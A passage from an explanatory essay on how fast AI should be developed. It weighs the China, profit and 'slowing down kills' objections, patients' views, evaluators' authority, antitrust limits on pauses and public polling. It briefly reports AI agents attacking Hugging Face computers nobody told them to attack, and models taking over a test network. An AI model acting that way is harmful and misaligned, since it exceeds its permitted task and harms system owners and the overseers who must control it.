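Anthropic has voluntarily started to delay some of its work. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research on improving future ones, and it has delayed the training of its next model from November to January. Two months is short compared with the years of delay that are optimal in some of Bostrom's models, but it is a real disadvantage for a company racing against competitors.

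### The China objection and the profit objection

On the day the September essay came out, Altman agreed with it and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected the idea because it would give China an advantage. Two days later Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

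Amodei opposes a full stop to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes combining domestic rules with a block on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei would have to explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

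*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. There is a tension in his China policy, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it chips. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the safety talks are meant to preserve an American lead. This combination is difficult but has worked before, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while trying to keep technology from each other.

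Other critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would protect Anthropic's profits. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) bases this argument on the company's finances. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls it regulatory capture, in which rules protect established companies instead of the public. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it so costly that no generic can enter the market.

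The suspicion is reasonable, because a safety test that costs $50 million is a nuisance to Anthropic but could bankrupt a small rival. But some of what Amodei asks for would hurt his company. He wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's training runs. According to Mowshowitz, he also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to protect itself would ask for the opposite. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, the swarm that attacked Hugging Face would be just as dangerous.

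### The claim that slowing down kills

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the best-known argument against any slowdown, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix.

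He had addressed the dangers four months earlier in an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued there that it is a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is math and code and has no motives. He said that people who warn of extinction could not name a testable hypothesis. He also argued that the greatest danger was China winning the AI race.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are good evidence against his first point. They were code, and they attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, whether or not they had anything like a motive. A system can do great harm while carrying out a task without being alive or hating anyone.

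His claim about lives is much better. A patient who dies in 2029 of a disease that doctors learn to cure in 2030 has lost as much as a patient killed by a bad drug, but newspapers will report only the second death. Regulators therefore tend to worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. Bostrom's calculations put the argument in a careful form that includes a probability of catastrophe. The manifesto includes the lives that fast progress would save, but it gives no such probability and leaves out any deaths that fast progress might cause.

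If slowing AI down is murder when people die as a result, so is speeding it up. Calling either choice murder doesn't help anyone decide between them, because both may kill people and neither side intends that. The decision still depends on how many people each choice would probably kill.

Andreessen also assumes that a slowdown in AI would slow medicine by the same amount. The effect would depend on which work slows down. A year's delay in training stronger general models would hardly change when the lung drug rentosertib reaches patients, because the drug is already in its last large trial. The delay could matter more for drugs that nobody has designed yet, especially if stronger models find targets that current models miss.

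Amodei's policies show that a person can want both to prevent AI's harms and to get its benefits sooner. In June 2026 he asked for government power to block dangerous models and, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, for reform at agencies such as the FDA so that they approve AI-discovered drugs faster. Faster approval could get treatments to patients sooner than faster model training would, without making a loss of control more likely.

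### Who speaks for patients

Andreessen and Amodei both invoke sick people in arguing about the pace of AI, but they reach opposite conclusions. Amodei has personal experience, since he survived cancer and his father died before his illness could be cured. But other people with a personal stake disagree about how fast AI should go. In June 2026, a woman with an inherited risk of cancer published an essay titled "I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast".

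Her essay disproves the claim that everyone who might need a cure wants AI to be developed quickly, but it doesn't show what most such people want. Her situation also differs from that of someone who is already dying. A person at risk may have decades for a treatment to arrive, so she can gain from a safer technology that comes later, while a patient with six months to live cannot. Both would be right about their own interests, and neither could agree to a risk on behalf of the other.

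HIV patients disagreed in public about how quickly drugs should be approved. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency sped up, and from 1992 it had a formal process for approving drugs on early signs of benefit. Then in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved the HIV drug saquinavir. Its members feared that patients would take drugs for years without learning whether they worked. Other activists were furious, because people were dying while the trials went on.

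Those activists disagreed over drugs they would take themselves and could each refuse, whereas nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Patients' wishes should therefore count heavily in decisions about medical trials. They should also count in decisions about superintelligence, but there patients are one of several groups who would bear the risk.

### Treating the promises and the fears as marketing

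Other critics distrust claims about both the benefits and the dangers of powerful AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise abundance and people who predict extinction are promoting the same idea, that enormously powerful AI is coming. In their view, talk of extinction makes ordinary software look more impressive and draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as badly paid data work, unreliable automated decisions and the use of artists' work without permission.

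AI companies' warnings can help their sales. In July 2026 a security expert called Anthropic's warnings about its own models "pure hype", according to *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), which says the company presents itself as the responsible one among its rivals. The record on cybersecurity is mixed, but it does not support calling the warnings pure hype. More than half of the AI-written reports that Stenberg examined for cURL described no security flaw, yet Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox with help from an Anthropic model. The British government's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has also seen two OpenAI models take over its hardest test network.

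The critics have a stronger case when they question AI's promised benefits. A forecast that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years comes from a man whose company needs investors, and the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug by October 2026. The forecast could still be true, but anyone who uses it to justify a large risk is asking people to accept that risk for a benefit that may not come.

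The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), though they do not dismiss AI as a trick. They expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, companies and governments adopt new tools slowly. The slow progress of AI-designed drugs fits this view well. But slow adoption delays the benefits more than it delays some of the harms. A hospital needs approvals, training and new equipment before it can use an AI safely, whereas a criminal can try a new model the day it is released.

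In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from other problems. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The two fears therefore don't seem to compete among the public. Legislators have limited time, however, so debate about extinction could still take time from other subjects in a parliament.

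The objection that warnings about AI are marketing is a good reason to look for evidence from someone who isn't selling anything, but it can't replace that evidence. A seller can profit from a fear that is justified, as makers of smoke alarms do.

### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says about the dangers but objects to a company head setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

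A share sale would add thousands of owners who expect profits, and they may object the next time the company wants to delay training a model, though the sale does not itself make a model dangerous.

Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines, while an evaluator invited by a company can only write a report.

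Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too small and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

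Evaluators' authority matters more than their pay. Bank supervisors also earn less than many of the bankers they watch, and some later work for banks, but they can still make a bank hand over its records. An outside evaluator without that power is better than none, because an honest one can notice a problem and resign publicly, but the public would have to rely on the company's continued goodwill.

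Karpf also says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That was already a little unfair in September, when Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. It has been plainly out of date since November, when Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defecting company can put the public at risk. Karpf could reply that a company is still drafting the law that would govern it. He would rather have existing agencies act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

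More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief reports the objection that they were asking the government to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

Each company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done for two months. An agreement between companies is legally harder. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and according to Lawfare, a joint pause would be illegal whatever its purpose if a court saw it as that kind of agreement. The risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed one in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once someone has made the capability safe. The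 more firmly the companies commit to this in advance, the greater their legal risk, so a promise firm enough to reassure the public is also the most likely to be challenged in court. Legislation could remove this legal risk.

Governments are a more legitimate choice than companies, but they are slow and have interests of their own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The United States had no federal law on AI safety in November 2026. The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate,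 because the midterm elections showed that voters were "unhappy about AI".

### What voters say

Polls from 2025 measured that unhappiness more exactly, though they came before the hacks and warnings of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent said they were equally both. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. When Pew asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, 57 per cent rated the risks high and 25 per cent rated the benefits high.

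Altman offered a partial explanation in August 2026, when he said the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits to the public (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, 2026). Pew's results suggest that poor explanation is not the whole problem. In the same survey, 66 per cent of people wanted AI to play at least a small part in developing new medicines, so many of them must have already accepted AI's best-known benefit and worried about AI anyway. Amodei wrote in June that opposition to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, which better publicity for cancer research would not relieve.

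In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Men were more likely than women to expect a positive effect, by 22 per cent to 12 per cent among the public and by 63 per cent to 36 per cent among the experts. Experts know more about the technology, but they are also more likely to profit from it, so it is unclear from the gap between experts and the public whether the public is too pessimistic or the experts are too optimistic.

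Gallup came closest to asking about the trade-off itself. In the spring of 2025 it asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Among Democrats, 88 per cent chose the rules, as did 79 per cent of Republicans and 79 per cent of independents.

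Such a large majority is unlikely to be an accident of wording, but the wording made the choice easy because respondents had to give up only speed. They might answer differently if told that slower development would delay a cancer drug by two years, or if told of a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Pollsters could test this by giving each version of the question to a randomly chosen part of the same sample. They would also need to ask separately about medical AI and superintelligence, because a person who wants more of the first and none of the second cannot say so when asked only about "AI".

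### Questions to ask about any such claim

Suppose a politician says that AI could cure Alzheimer's disease within ten years, so the government must not slow it down. Five questions help to assess this claim.

1. *Which benefit?* A drug for Alzheimer's disease is a reason to speed up the work on that drug. It is a reason to build stronger general models only if present ones are not good enough to find it.
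2. *Which harm?* The politician may be thinking of biased software or lost jobs, while opponents are thinking of a pandemic or a loss of control. A benefit can outweigh the first and still be far too small to justify the second.
3. *Does one depend on the other?* Alzheimer's drugs need long trials. The one that led to the approval of lecanemab, a drug that slows the disease slightly, followed about 1,800 people for 18 months. A cyberattack that closed the hospitals, or a scandal that drove volunteers away, would also stop the cure.
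4. *Who bears each?* Patients and their families would gain from the cure, and so would the company that sold it. Everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe, including people in countries where hardly any patient could afford the drug.
5. *Can it be undone?* A government that has slowed AI down too much can change its mind, though patients whose disease got worse in the meantime will not recover what they lost. A government that has allowed a system nobody can control may have no way to change its mind.
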